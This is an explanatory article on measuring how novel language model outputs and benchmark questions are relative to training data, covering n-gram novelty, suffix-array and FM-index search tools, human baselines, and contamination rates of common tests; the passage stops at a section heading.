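# Estimating How Novel a Model's Inputs and Outputs Are Relative to Its Training Data

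## What it means for text to be new relative to training data

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assigns probabilities to sequences of text. A text is novel relative to a model's training data when that data contains neither the text nor anything close to it, so novelty depends on what counts as close. The text can be something the model wrote or something a person gave it, such as an exam question. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, pointed out that fluency alone does not show whether a model composed its output or copied it. If a model reproduces a coherent paragraph from its training data, that is no evidence that it can write coherently itself.

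### Training and the training corpus

Models read and write in tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. In an example from Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, "undoubtedly" is a single token while "bestest" is split into pieces. Given the tokens so far, a model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm runs the model over real text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. To generate text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. The model can copy training text word for word without looking up a stored document, because training can make one particular continuation very probable.

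Developers train language models in stages, and each stage is unusually well documented for Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining stage of 5.93 trillion tokens, about 76% of them from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from computer code. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering, and a further stage gets the model used to long documents. Post-training comes last. It usually starts with example answers for the model to imitate, moves on to pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check.

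The training corpus is all of this text together. Post-training text is a small part of it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion post-training tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. But post-training text is also the part that most resembles test questions. SmolTalk2, another public post-training dataset, includes synthetic questions derived from the training portion of GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. This is legitimate, since that portion is meant for training. Still, anyone who searched only the pretraining text would miss these questions and underestimate how familiar the GSM8K test is to the model.

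### Four levels of sameness

Anyone who assembles a corpus has to decide when two texts are the same. Ettinger and colleagues began deduplication with 38.7 billion web documents and found that 67% were exact copies of others. They classed 23% of the remainder as near-copies, such as pages that differ only in a header or footer. These are the easy cases, which software can find by comparing characters or words.

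Harder cases show up with a sentence such as "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." It comes from MBPP, a benchmark (a standard test) of short Python programming problems, and flattening means turning a list that contains other lists into one plain list. Suppose the training corpus holds a single text that bears on it. That text could be:

- a verbatim copy of the sentence;
- a near-verbatim copy, such as "Write a program to flatten a given nested list structure";
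- a paraphrase, such as "Code a routine that turns lists within lists into one flat list";
- a different text that teaches the same solution.

The last of these is a real case. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a Python function in Olmo 3's midtraining data whose documentation describes its input as "A list that may contain other lists" and includes no instruction to write anything. The code doesn't resemble MBPP's solution either, because it calls itself on each inner list, while MBPP's solution keeps a stack of lists still to process. Yet a model that has learned this function can solve the MBPP problem. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item when learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, however different the wording.

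The simplest way to compare texts is to count shared n-grams. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens or words, so the ten-word MBPP sentence contains seven 4-grams ("write a function to", "a function to flatten" and so on) and three 8-grams. A text's n-novelty is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the corpus. The count for the MBPP sentence is as follows.

| The one relevant text in the corpus | New 4-grams | New 8-grams |
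|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 0 of 7 | 0 of 3 |
| Near-verbatim copy | 3 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Paraphrase | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Different text, same solution | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 |

Replacing "function" with "program" makes every 8-gram containing that word new. A paraphrase that changes the wording throughout shares no 8-grams with the original, so it scores the same as an unrelated text.

Embeddings are meant to fill that gap. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a separate model computes from a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *u* and *v* is their cosine similarity:

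cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Cosine similarity is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two embeddings, divided by the product of their lengths. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The value is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance.

*Semantic Textual Similarity*, a page in the documentation of Sentence Transformers, a software library that computes embeddings, reports similarity scores for pairs of sentences. "The new movie is awesome" and "The new movie is so great" score 0.89. "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!" score 0.67, though they have no words in common. The first of those sentences and "He drove to the stadium" score 0.10.

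This scale has no natural point at which a text becomes new. *Innovation* (2026), a paper on why models make false statements, counts a statement as new if its similarity to every training statement is below 0.95. It uses the same embedding model as the examples above, so its rule would count the two movie sentences as new relative to each other, which few readers would accept. Texts can also score as similar when they differ in substance. For example, two programming problems can be close in topic and vocabulary but need different solutions. For this reason, Spiesberger and colleagues used cosine similarity only to find candidate pairs, then had a language model judge whether each pair matched.

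### New questions and new answers

Novelty of inputs matters mostly for testing. If a test question, or an equivalent one, is in the training corpus, the test is contaminated, and a correct answer may reflect earlier exposure rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Novelty of outputs matters because copied text can leak private information, as McCoy and colleagues note, or raise copyright questions. Copied text also provides little evidence of whether the model has learned to combine familiar parts in new ways.

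A model's output can be new when its input is not, and vice versa. It can answer a new question with a stock paragraph from the web, or answer a question it saw a hundred times in training with a new sentence. The novelty of a test's questions and the originality of the model's answers therefore have to be checked separately. The relevant degree of similarity also varies. Privacy and copyright disputes mostly concern verbatim and near-verbatim copies, but on a programming test, having trained on the same solution written differently can distort the results as much as having trained on an exact copy.

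Output novelty is also easy to confuse with diversity, which is how much a model's outputs differ from one another. In the two extreme cases McCoy and colleagues give, a model that copies many different training sentences is diverse but not novel, and one that keeps producing the same new sentence is novel but not diverse.

### Three questions and three methods

N-gram overlap tests whether a text occurs in the corpus by searching for sequences of words from the text. Search indexes make this feasible across trillions of tokens.

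Nearest-neighbour distance is the smallest distance between the text's embedding and the embedding of any item in the corpus.

Some questions about novelty concern what a sample has not yet shown, rather than whether a particular text is new. For example, someone who has collected a thousand answers from a model may want to know what further sampling would turn up. Unseen-species statistics treat each distinct word, fact or answer as a species. They use the number of species seen only once or twice to estimate quantities such as the missing mass, which is the probability that the next draw belongs to a species not yet seen.

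### Why a score needs a human baseline

The table above assumed a corpus with one relevant text. A real corpus contains "write a function to" many times, and almost any new sentence contains short runs that somebody has used before. Nearly all long runs are new, even in unremarkable prose. An n-novelty score therefore means little until it is compared with the score of ordinary new human writing, measured the same way.

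*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) shows how much a human baseline changes the interpretation of a novelty rate. In text generated by Pythia-12B, 93% of 10-grams did not occur in the model's public training corpus, compared with 98% in new human-written text. So although most of the model's 10-grams were new, it repeated 10-grams from the corpus more than three times as often as people did (7% against 2%).

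The human-written baseline text must also be new relative to the training data, which is hard to ensure. McCoy and colleagues used held-out text from the same source as each model's training data. When Merrill and colleagues did the same with the Pile, the web-scale corpus used to train Pythia, a quarter of the held-out documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text, and 2.4% appeared in it whole. This overlap makes human writing look far less novel than it is, so the model looks original by comparison. Merrill and colleagues therefore switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's collection date.

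Distances need the same treatment because search software tends to give higher scores to shorter documents and to information near a document's beginning, so a raw similarity of 0.8 can mean different things for texts of different lengths. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) divides each model output's score by the median score of human-written text cut into pieces of the same length. A result of 1 then means that the output is about as close to the corpus as human writing is, and a higher result means that it is closer.

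### What "not found" leaves open

A search can cover only available text, and many developers release a model's parameters but not its training data. Full measurement is therefore possible only for open-data models, which *Represented but misread* (2026) describes as "open beyond their weights". These include Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus. The newest is a suite of five small models that Ai2 released with the training data on November 30, 2026, and presents in *Introducing Olmicro* as a successor to Pythia. Spiesberger and colleagues concede that open-data models are few and may not be representative.

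Even when training data is open, researchers may search only part of it. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only a 1% random sample of its pretraining data, and even that took about two days on eight high-end processors. The text that researchers search is called the reference corpus. When it is smaller than the training corpus, the search may miss a copy that is in the part they left out.

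A model may be able to reproduce a text even if a complete search of its training data doesn't find it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly, meaning that it produced the last 25 tokens when given the first 25. Then they deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the training data and trained new models on what was left. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Some of these passages had near-copies that the exact filter missed, some survived as shorter fragments, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen that part of it. When stricter filters also removed partial matches, the share fell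 to about 1%, so most of the completions were due to the first filter's narrow definition of a match. But no choice of *n* was safe, because Liu and colleagues also trained models to reproduce a target text using data that shared no n-gram with it.

Text that is not found in the training data is also not necessarily good. Random nonsense is highly novel, and McCoy and colleagues found that every change of generation settings that made text more novel also made it worse by their proxy for quality. *Innovation* has more direct evidence for factual statements. It used very simple language models that pick each word from the one to six words before it, and the share of statements that were new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges considered false. Modern chatbots are far more capable, so the link may well be looser for them. Davydov and colleagues scored only correct answers when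 they measured novelty on mathematics and factual questions. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so they labelled a subset of those outputs by hand and checked that removing the incoherent ones left the scores much the same.

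## Matching a model's output against its training text word for word

The same text can look derivative or original depending on *n*, so Merrill and colleagues compute n-novelty for every *n* and plot it as a curve. The curve never falls as *n* grows, because a corpus that contains a run of five tokens also contains every shorter run inside it.

### From "lloyd" to a novelty curve

Merrill and colleagues explain the calculation with a toy corpus, "hello$world$", in which each character is a token and $ marks the end of a document. Suppose a model outputs "lloyd". One of its five characters, "y", is new, so its 1-novelty is 1/5. Two of its four pairs, "oy" and "yd", are new, so its 2-novelty is 2/4. Two of its three 3-grams, "loy" and "oyd", are new, so its 3-novelty is 2/3. Both of its 4-grams are new, so its 4-novelty is 2/2.

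A second measure, the non-novel suffix length (NNSL), does not require choosing *n*. At a given token, it is the length of the longest run of tokens that ends there and occurs in the corpus.

| Token | l | l | o | y | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest match ending here | l | ll | llo | none | d |
| NNSL | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The mean NNSL of "lloyd" is 1.4 and the maximum is 3. The five values are also enough to reconstruct the whole curve, because an n-gram is new exactly when the NNSL at its last token is smaller than *n*. For an output of *N* tokens:

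n-novelty = (number of tokens with NNSL below *n* − (*n* − 1)) / (*N* − (*n* − 1))

The subtraction removes the first *n* − 1 tokens from the count because no n-gram can end at them. For "lloyd" and *n* = 2, three tokens have an NNSL below 2. Subtracting 1 leaves 2, and dividing by the four pairs gives 2/4 again.

A few long copies can dominate the mean. If a 1,000-token document is a complete copy, its NNSL rises from 1 at the first token to 1,000 at the last and averages about 500, roughly 100 times the average for new human writing. McCoy and colleagues used a very similar score, the length of the shortest new run ending at each word, and capped it at 5 to limit this effect.

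### Searching trillions of tokens

McCoy and colleagues could look up n-grams by brute force because their largest corpus was only 40 GB. The Pile is about thirty times larger, and newer corpora run to trillions of tokens. Tabulating every n-gram in advance doesn't work either. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Infini-gram* that a table of all the 5-grams in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus would take up 28 TB, and such tables grow almost exponentially with *n*.

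Their solution was a suffix array, which is an alphabetical index of every position in the corpus. A suffix is the text from one position to the end, so "hello$world$" has twelve. In alphabetical order, with $ before the letters, they are:

$, $world$, d$, ello$world$, hello$world$, ld$, llo$world$, lo$world$, o$world$, orld$, rld$, world$

All occurrences of a run are next to each other in this list. For example, three entries begin with "l", so the corpus contains that letter three times. To find a run, the software looks at the middle of the list, works out which half the run belongs in, and repeats the process with that half. This takes about 40 steps for 1.4 trillion tokens. The array stores only the starting position of each suffix, so each token takes up 7 bytes, 2 for the text and 5 for the position. Building the index for 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one large machine,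 and counting a run in it takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

Merrill and colleagues built their search tool, Rusty-DAWG, on a different structure, the compacted directed acyclic word graph. This is a network of states joined by arrows, in which every run of tokens in the corpus is a path from the start. The software reads a model's output one token at a time and follows the matching arrow. When no arrow fits the next token, as with "y" after "llo", it drops tokens from the front of the current match until an arrow fits or nothing is left. The length of the match at each step is the NNSL. One pass over the output therefore gives the NNSL at every token, in a time that doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. The drawback is memory use, since the graph takes 29 bytes per corpus token.

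For even larger collections, storage becomes the main constraint. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array that is common in bioinformatics. It sorts the same suffixes, but for each one it stores only the character just before it. Suffixes that begin alike often have the same character before them (in English, "he " usually follows a "t"), so this list of characters compresses well. The software can rebuild the text from this list, working backwards one character at a time, so the index needs no separate copy of the text and only every 32nd entry of the suffix array. The index is 44% of the size of the original text, but queries are slower because the software has to reconstruct what the index leaves out.

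The Pile, about 1.3 TB of text, shows the trade-off.

| Index | Approximate size for the Pile | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| Word graph (Rusty-DAWG) | 9.8 TB | 100 to 1,000 tokens of output per second, on cheap machines |
| Suffix array (infini-gram) | 2.7 TB | under 20 milliseconds per count, on 1.4 trillion tokens |
| FM-index (infini-gram mini) | 0.6 TB | 0.4 seconds for short strings, up to 25 seconds for 1,000 characters, on larger corpora |

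Xu and colleagues used the savings to index 46 TB of text, mainly to look for test questions in it. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025), a dissertation by infini-gram's lead developer, reports that the collection had grown to 83 TB. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) uses more storage to make searches faster. It rearranges the suffix array so that an exact lookup needs only one disk access, which makes it about 33 times faster than infini-gram. Its index for 1.4 trillion tokens takes up 21.6 TB, about twice as much as infini-gram's for a corpus of that size. It can also find runs that differ from the query by a few words, though thorough paraphrases are harder to find.

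### What OLMoTrace shows

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) added this kind of search to the website where the public can chat with Ai2's OLMo models. After a model answers, users can highlight the passages that occur word for word in its training corpus. Clicking a passage shows documents that contain it, most with the address of the original web page. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the search covers all 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, including post-training data.

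An answer of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 runs, too many to look up one by one. OLMoTrace instead makes one lookup for each starting point, searching for all the text from there to the end of the answer. The corpus almost never contains such a long text, but OLMoTrace can find the longest match by comparing the text with the entries on either side of where it would go in the alphabetical list. In the toy corpus, "lloyd" would go between "llo$world$" and "lo$world$". It shares its first three characters with the former and only its first with the latter, so the longest match starting at its first letter is "llo".

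The software trims matches that cross a sentence boundary or cut a word in half, and drops any shorter matches that lie inside longer ones. It then keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, favouring long matches and rare words. For each match it retrieves up to ten documents, which it ranks by how well their wording fits the conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

The paper's examples range from facts to arithmetic. When a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" also appeared in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. When a model solved a competition problem in combinatorics, one line of its calculation also appeared in the post-training data. Liu reports that in 98 conversations from internal use, the matches averaged 10.4 tokens and 2.4% of the retrieved documents came from post-training. Post-training contributes only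 about 0.05% of the documents in the corpus, so its documents were retrieved about 45 times as often as they would be if documents were picked at random.

A highlighted passage does not prove that the model learned the words from the document shown, as the OLMoTrace paper warns. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion experiment of Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues with OLMo-2-1B, removing every exact copy of 1,000 memorized passages from the training data. A model trained on the remaining data still completed a significant fraction of them. A search of the original corpus would have found exact copies of these passages, even though the model did not need those copies to complete them.

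### GPT-2 and Pythia compared with people

In 2021, McCoy and colleagues made the first broad comparison between models and human writers. They studied three small models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, along with GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model continued the openings of 1,000 documents held out from its training data, writing about 1,000 words for each. The human baseline was the original text that followed each opening.

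In short runs of words, the models' text was less novel than human text. Only 2% to 3% of the Wikipedia models' bigrams (pairs of words) were new, compared with 6% of the human bigrams. For trigrams, the share was 17% to 22% for the models and 31% for the human text. In runs longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text. In one model's output, 74% of sentences had an overall grammatical structure that no training sentence had, so the model was not just putting new words into old templates.

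In exceptional cases, GPT-2 reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words from its training data. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models copy at this length when the training data is repetitive, and found that the 100-word runs that models copied appeared in the data far more often than typical 100-word runs. For example, all three models trained on Wikipedia produced the same 100-word run, which appears 56 times in the encyclopedia's formulaic articles about an annual rowing race.

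Merrill and colleagues asked the same question about larger models. They generated 500 texts of 1,000 tokens each from eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They gave the models no prompt and sampled from the full probability distribution. The main human baseline was 500 documents written after the Pile's collection date.

This time, the models' text was more novel than the human text in short *n*-grams. In text from the 12-billion-parameter model, 8% of bigrams were new, compared with 5% in the human text. From *n* = 5 upwards, the model's text was less novel, with 93% of its 10-grams new, compared with 98% in the human text. At *n* = 100, the gap had narrowed to 99% against 100%.

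Many of the copied runs were pieces of software licences and standard lines of code. One 64-token run from the Apache licence occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. A programmer who pastes in a licence copies just as much, but the human baseline consisted of Reddit posts and scientific papers, which rarely contain licences. So part of the gap probably comes from the kind of text Pythia produced rather than a stronger tendency to copy.

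The NNSL figures show how much model size and generation settings matter.

| Text | Mean NNSL | Longest match |
|---|---|---|
| Human text written after the Pile | 4.74 | 66 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 4.18 | 187 |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 5.07 | 270 |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 6.19 | 376 |
| The same, temperature 0.5 | 14.22 | 983 |
| Held-out text from the Pile | 29.94 | 1,000 |

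Larger models produced longer matches with the corpus, perhaps because they have more capacity to memorize. The three smallest models had a lower mean match length than the human text, though their longest matches were far longer than any in the human text. Prompting made less difference than model size. When Merrill and colleagues gave the largest model the first 100 tokens of a training document, the mean rose to 7.56 but the median stayed the same, so the increase came from a few longer matches.

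Temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens, had a much bigger effect. At 1 the software samples from the model's probabilities as they are, and at 0 it always picks the most probable token. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced the share of new 10-grams from 93% to 71%. At 0 the share was 69%, but that figure deserves little weight because a model with no prompt and no randomness can only write one document. The same limitation applies to the paper's most extreme result, a search for high-probability sequences that ended in a 408-token run from the training data.

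Merrill and colleagues also measured how well the largest Pythia model predicted held-out text, comparing its error on tokens that completed a run from the training data with its error on tokens that didn't. For runs of more than ten tokens, the error was about half as large when the complete run was in the training data. Some of that difference may arise because common phrases are easier to predict anyway. The difference would still explain the effect of temperature, because if continuations from the training data are already among the likeliest, a lower temperature will produce more of them.

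Liu, Min and colleagues compared text from several other models with the Pile and again found that always choosing the most likely token led to longer matches than in human text, and that larger models had slightly longer matches than smaller ones. The text closest to human writing came from nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens that together reach a given probability. A claim about how much a model copies is therefore incomplete without the settings used to generate the text.

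### Why the two studies disagree

McCoy and colleagues found model text less novel than human text in short runs of text and more novel in long ones, while Merrill and colleagues found the opposite.

The results conflict on long runs because McCoy and colleagues used held-out text as their baseline. Pythia's text was also more novel, at every length, when compared with held-out human text from the Pile. It was less novel only when compared with later human writing.

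The conflict over short runs is harder to settle. Merrill and colleagues suggest that larger models and larger corpora may be responsible, but the two teams also sampled text differently, which could explain the disagreement without any effect of scale. McCoy and colleagues let the models choose only among the 40 most likely words at each step, which removes many of the odd choices that create new bigrams. When Merrill and colleagues used restrictive settings, Pythia's novelty fell below that of the later human text for short runs too. McCoy and colleagues also counted a run as copied if it repeated the prompt or the model's own earlier words, but their results changed little when they counted only copies from the training data.

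### How the baseline decides the verdict

By mean NNSL, the largest Pythia model's matches are about a fifth as long as those in held-out Pile text and 30% longer than those in later human writing. Whether the model's text counts as more or less novel therefore depends on which baseline is right.

Duplicated text makes the held-out mean so high. Of the held-out documents, 13.6% share a run of 100 tokens with the training text, and the 12 documents that appear there in full contribute about 12 of the 30 tokens in the mean.

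Merrill and colleagues used an argument from entropy, the unpredictability of text, to show that new writing should almost never share such long runs with a huge corpus by chance. If no possible next token ever has a probability above some number *q* < 1, the probability that *n* new tokens match one particular run in the corpus is at most *q*ⁿ. A corpus of |*C*| tokens contains at most |*C*| different runs of that length, so the probability of matching any of them is at most |*C*| × *q*ⁿ.

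Real text contains some predictable tokens, such as the end of a fixed phrase. Merrill and colleagues therefore assumed that only 90% of the tokens in a run are uncertain, which changes the bound to:

probability that a run is new ≥ 1 − |*C*| × *q*^(0.9*n*)

They used the Pile's 334 billion tokens for |*C*|. They based *q* on how well the best models predict the Pile, about 1.8 bits per token, which makes *q* about 0.29. Each extra token then makes a chance match about three times less likely, so a few dozen tokens are enough to make one unlikely even in a very large corpus.

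Merrill and colleagues concluded that almost all runs of 23 or more tokens should be new. The last line of their derivation mistakenly applies the factor of 0.9 to *q* instead of to the exponent. With the formula above, the bound is uninformative at 23 tokens, starts to apply at 24 and exceeds 99% at 28. The correction doesn't change the conclusion about the held-out documents. For a run of 50 tokens, the bound puts the probability of a chance match below one in a trillion, so the quarter of held-out documents that share such a run with the training text cannot do so by chance.

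The weak point is the assumption that 90% of tokens are uncertain, which Merrill and colleagues call possibly strong. An average of 1.8 bits per token doesn't mean that nearly every token is that unpredictable. The infini-gram experiments suggest that predictable tokens come in clusters. Liu, Min and colleagues analyzed held-out Pile text after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with it. Where at least the last 15 tokens matched a run in the corpus, the corpus alone predicted the next token more than 75% of the time. People quote, cite and use set phrases, and once a quotation has begun, its next word is nearly certain. So a long match is strong evidence of a common source, but that source may be a proverb or a licence rather than a duplicated document. The later human text stayed within the bound, although it contained a match of 66 tokens.

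Some researchers now search the training data before they call a text unseen. To find documents that OLMo 2 had not encountered, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) searched all 13 components of the model's pretraining and midtraining data, 8.3 TiB in total, for runs of at least 40 words shared with the candidates. It replaced 156 candidates as a result, though shorter or heavily reworded overlaps could still remain.

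Researchers still use held-out baselines, however. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) compares several text generators trained on a collection of web pages. In text from a conventional language model, 0.42% of 13-grams occurred in an index of two million training documents, compared with 2.7% in held-out human text. The low figure shows that the model was not reproducing that part of its training data on a large scale. It can't show that the model was more original than human writers, because web pages share quotations and boilerplate, as the paper points out, and Merrill and colleagues' experience suggests that held-out pages may duplicate training pages too.

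### What newer searches add

Most corpus searches of this kind focus on medium-length runs. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) uses 4-, 5- and 6-grams, on the grounds that almost no shorter runs are new and almost all longer ones are. That range is sensible for comparing ordinary wording but less suitable for detecting copying, which depends on finding the rare long matches.

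High token probabilities do not reliably show that a model's output occurs in its training data, so they cannot replace a search. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) prompted Pythia-6.9B with short quotations from Wikipedia articles on genetics, nuclear physics, drugs and cryptography. They then collected every six-token run in the continuations where each token had a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41% of these runs occurred in the Pile, the model's training data, ranging from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs.

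Confidence is therefore a poor substitute for a search, partly because a model can be confident when it is repeating its prompt, which was at least partly the case for 21% of the runs. The 41% is probably too low, because Pythia and the search index split text into tokens differently, so the search could miss a run that was in the Pile word for word. Wuhrmann and colleagues recommend building the index with the model's own tokenizer. The FM-index of Xu and colleagues avoids the problem by storing plain text instead of tokens.

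The Pythia models have had no post-training, so results from them are limited evidence about chatbots. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after post-training, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The models continued human texts of five kinds, and the team searched for matches to the continuations in about 600 billion tokens of text from before 2023. Their main measure is the average length, in words, of the longest match that starts at each word. Apart from the unit, this equals the mean NNSL, since both count every matching run in a text exactly once. They also report the share of words in matches of at least ten words.

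| Kind of text | Mean match: human / before / after post-training | Words in long matches: human / before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 / 8.8 / 6.3 | 65% / 38% / 24% |
| Fiction | 10.3 / 6.8 / 5.2 | 68% / 26% / 12% |
| News | 11.7 / 7.8 / 5.3 | 55% / 25% / 12% |
| College essays | 10.7 / 5.7 / 4.9 | 52% / 13% / 8% |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 / 5.1 / 4.8 | 19% / 8% / 5% |

In every row, the human text overlaps most with the corpus and the post-trained models' text overlaps least. The search corpus includes the sources of some of the human texts, such as a collection of scientific papers and an essay website, so many of those texts matched themselves. The difference in overlap therefore doesn't show that chatbots are more original than people. For opinion pieces, where the corpus had less of the source material, the human lead in mean match length was much smaller.

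The comparison between models before and after post-training doesn't have that flaw, and the difference is in the same direction for all five kinds of text. But it has two other flaws. The models without post-training received a longer piece of the original text to continue, while the post-trained ones received a task description and a shorter opening, which may have made it easier for the models without post-training to fall back on a known document. More importantly, the reference corpus was a stand-in for pretraining data and contained none of the models' post-training data, so a stock phrase that a chatbot learned from example answers would count as new. The evidence supports Anand and colleagues' claim that post-training moves models away from the wording of human text. Testing whether it also makes models copy less from all their training data would require a search like OLMoTrace's,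 which includes the post-training data.

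## Matching test questions against training data to detect contamination

The searches described so far start from a model's output. To look for contamination, developers run the same kind of search on test questions.

### The standard check

Most contamination checks follow the same six steps:

1. Normalize the text, usually by lowercasing it and deleting punctuation, so that trivial differences don't hide a match.
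2. Cut each test item into n-grams.
3. Look up each n-gram in the reference corpus.
4. Turn the matches into a score between 0 and 1 for each item.
5. Compare the score with a threshold. Items above it count as contaminated, and the rest count as clean.
6. Act on the result. Before training, developers can delete the matching documents from the training data. After training, they can report the model's score on the clean items alone.

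Developers use different n-gram lengths, scores and thresholds, so the same item can be flagged as contaminated under one rule but not under another. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit et al., 2024) compares several ways of computing the score. Suppose a test item is 20 tokens long, its first nine tokens occur in one training document, and a separate run of eight tokens occurs in another. With *n* = 8, the first run contains two matching n-grams and the second contains one.

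| Way of scoring | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of n-grams that match | 3 of 13 | 0.23 |
| Share of tokens inside any match | 17 of 20 | 0.85 |
| Share of tokens inside the longest match | 9 of 20 | 0.45 |

A developer who discards items when 70% of their n-grams match would keep this item, but one who discards items when 80% of their tokens lie inside a match would drop it.

Both of these thresholds come from real models. Singh and colleagues summarize the rules that developers published.

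| Model | What the developers looked for | When an item counted as contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Runs of 8 to 13 words, depending on the test | One match was enough |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Three random 50-character strings from the item | One match was enough |
| PaLM (Google) | Matching n-grams | More than 70% of the item's n-grams matched |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | Runs of at least 10 tokens, with up to four mismatches allowed | Two cut-offs, at 20% and 80% of the item's tokens |

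For Llama 3, Meta used 8-grams.

The 13-gram, the upper end of the GPT-3 range, is still a common choice, but it can't match items shorter than 13 words, such as the ten-word MBPP sentence about flattening a list. The 50-character strings used for GPT-4 are usually shorter than that. In the MBPP sentence, fifty characters cover the first nine words and the start of the tenth. But the GPT-4 method checks only three random strings per item. If the training data contains half of a long test item, all three will fall outside the copied half about one time in eight.

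### How contaminated common tests are

Xu and colleagues, whose compressed index made 46 TB of text searchable, replaced the three random strings with a systematic set. They take a 50-character string starting at every word of the item, as long as 50 characters remain, and compute:

score = (number of strings that occur in the corpus) / (number of strings)

They call an item clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% to just under 80%, and dirty at 80% or above. The MBPP sentence has 58 characters and yields three strings, starting at "Write", "a" and "function". A verbatim copy in the corpus gives a score of 1. If the only copy replaces "function" with "program", none of the three strings matches and the score is 0.

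Xu and colleagues applied this score to 24 tests, using at most 1,000 items from each. They searched the Pile, DCLM-baseline (a filtered web collection), and recent snapshots from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages). The table gives the percentage of dirty items for some of the tests.

| Test | Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Common Crawl, January 2025 | Common Crawl, February 2025 |
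|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
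| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Older tests of knowledge and reading have the highest contamination rates, while mathematics and programming tests are mostly clean. New tests start out clean but later leak into the collections. AIME 2024 could not have been in the older collections, but three of its 30 problems were in the January 2025 snapshot. Xu and colleagues traced the copies to test writers who took their questions from the web, online quizzes that reuse test questions, and blogs and papers that quote them as examples.

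The rates also depend heavily on which pages a crawler visited. SQuAD's rate rose from 2.7% to 33% from one monthly snapshot to the next. None of these figures is the contamination rate of a particular model, since developers combine and filter web data differently.

A copied question is most damaging when the answer comes with it. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the dirty items. In DCLM-baseline, it classified 83% as appearing with the correct answer in the test's format and another 11% as appearing without the answer. For reading tests, though, Xu and colleagues searched only for the passage, not the question. The answer to a SQuAD question is a phrase from the passage, so any copy of the passage contains it, even if nobody has posted the question. SQuAD and CoQA, another reading test, account for more than a quarter of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline, so the 83% may overstate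 how often a model could have learned the question and answer together.

### Choosing the rule by its effect on scores

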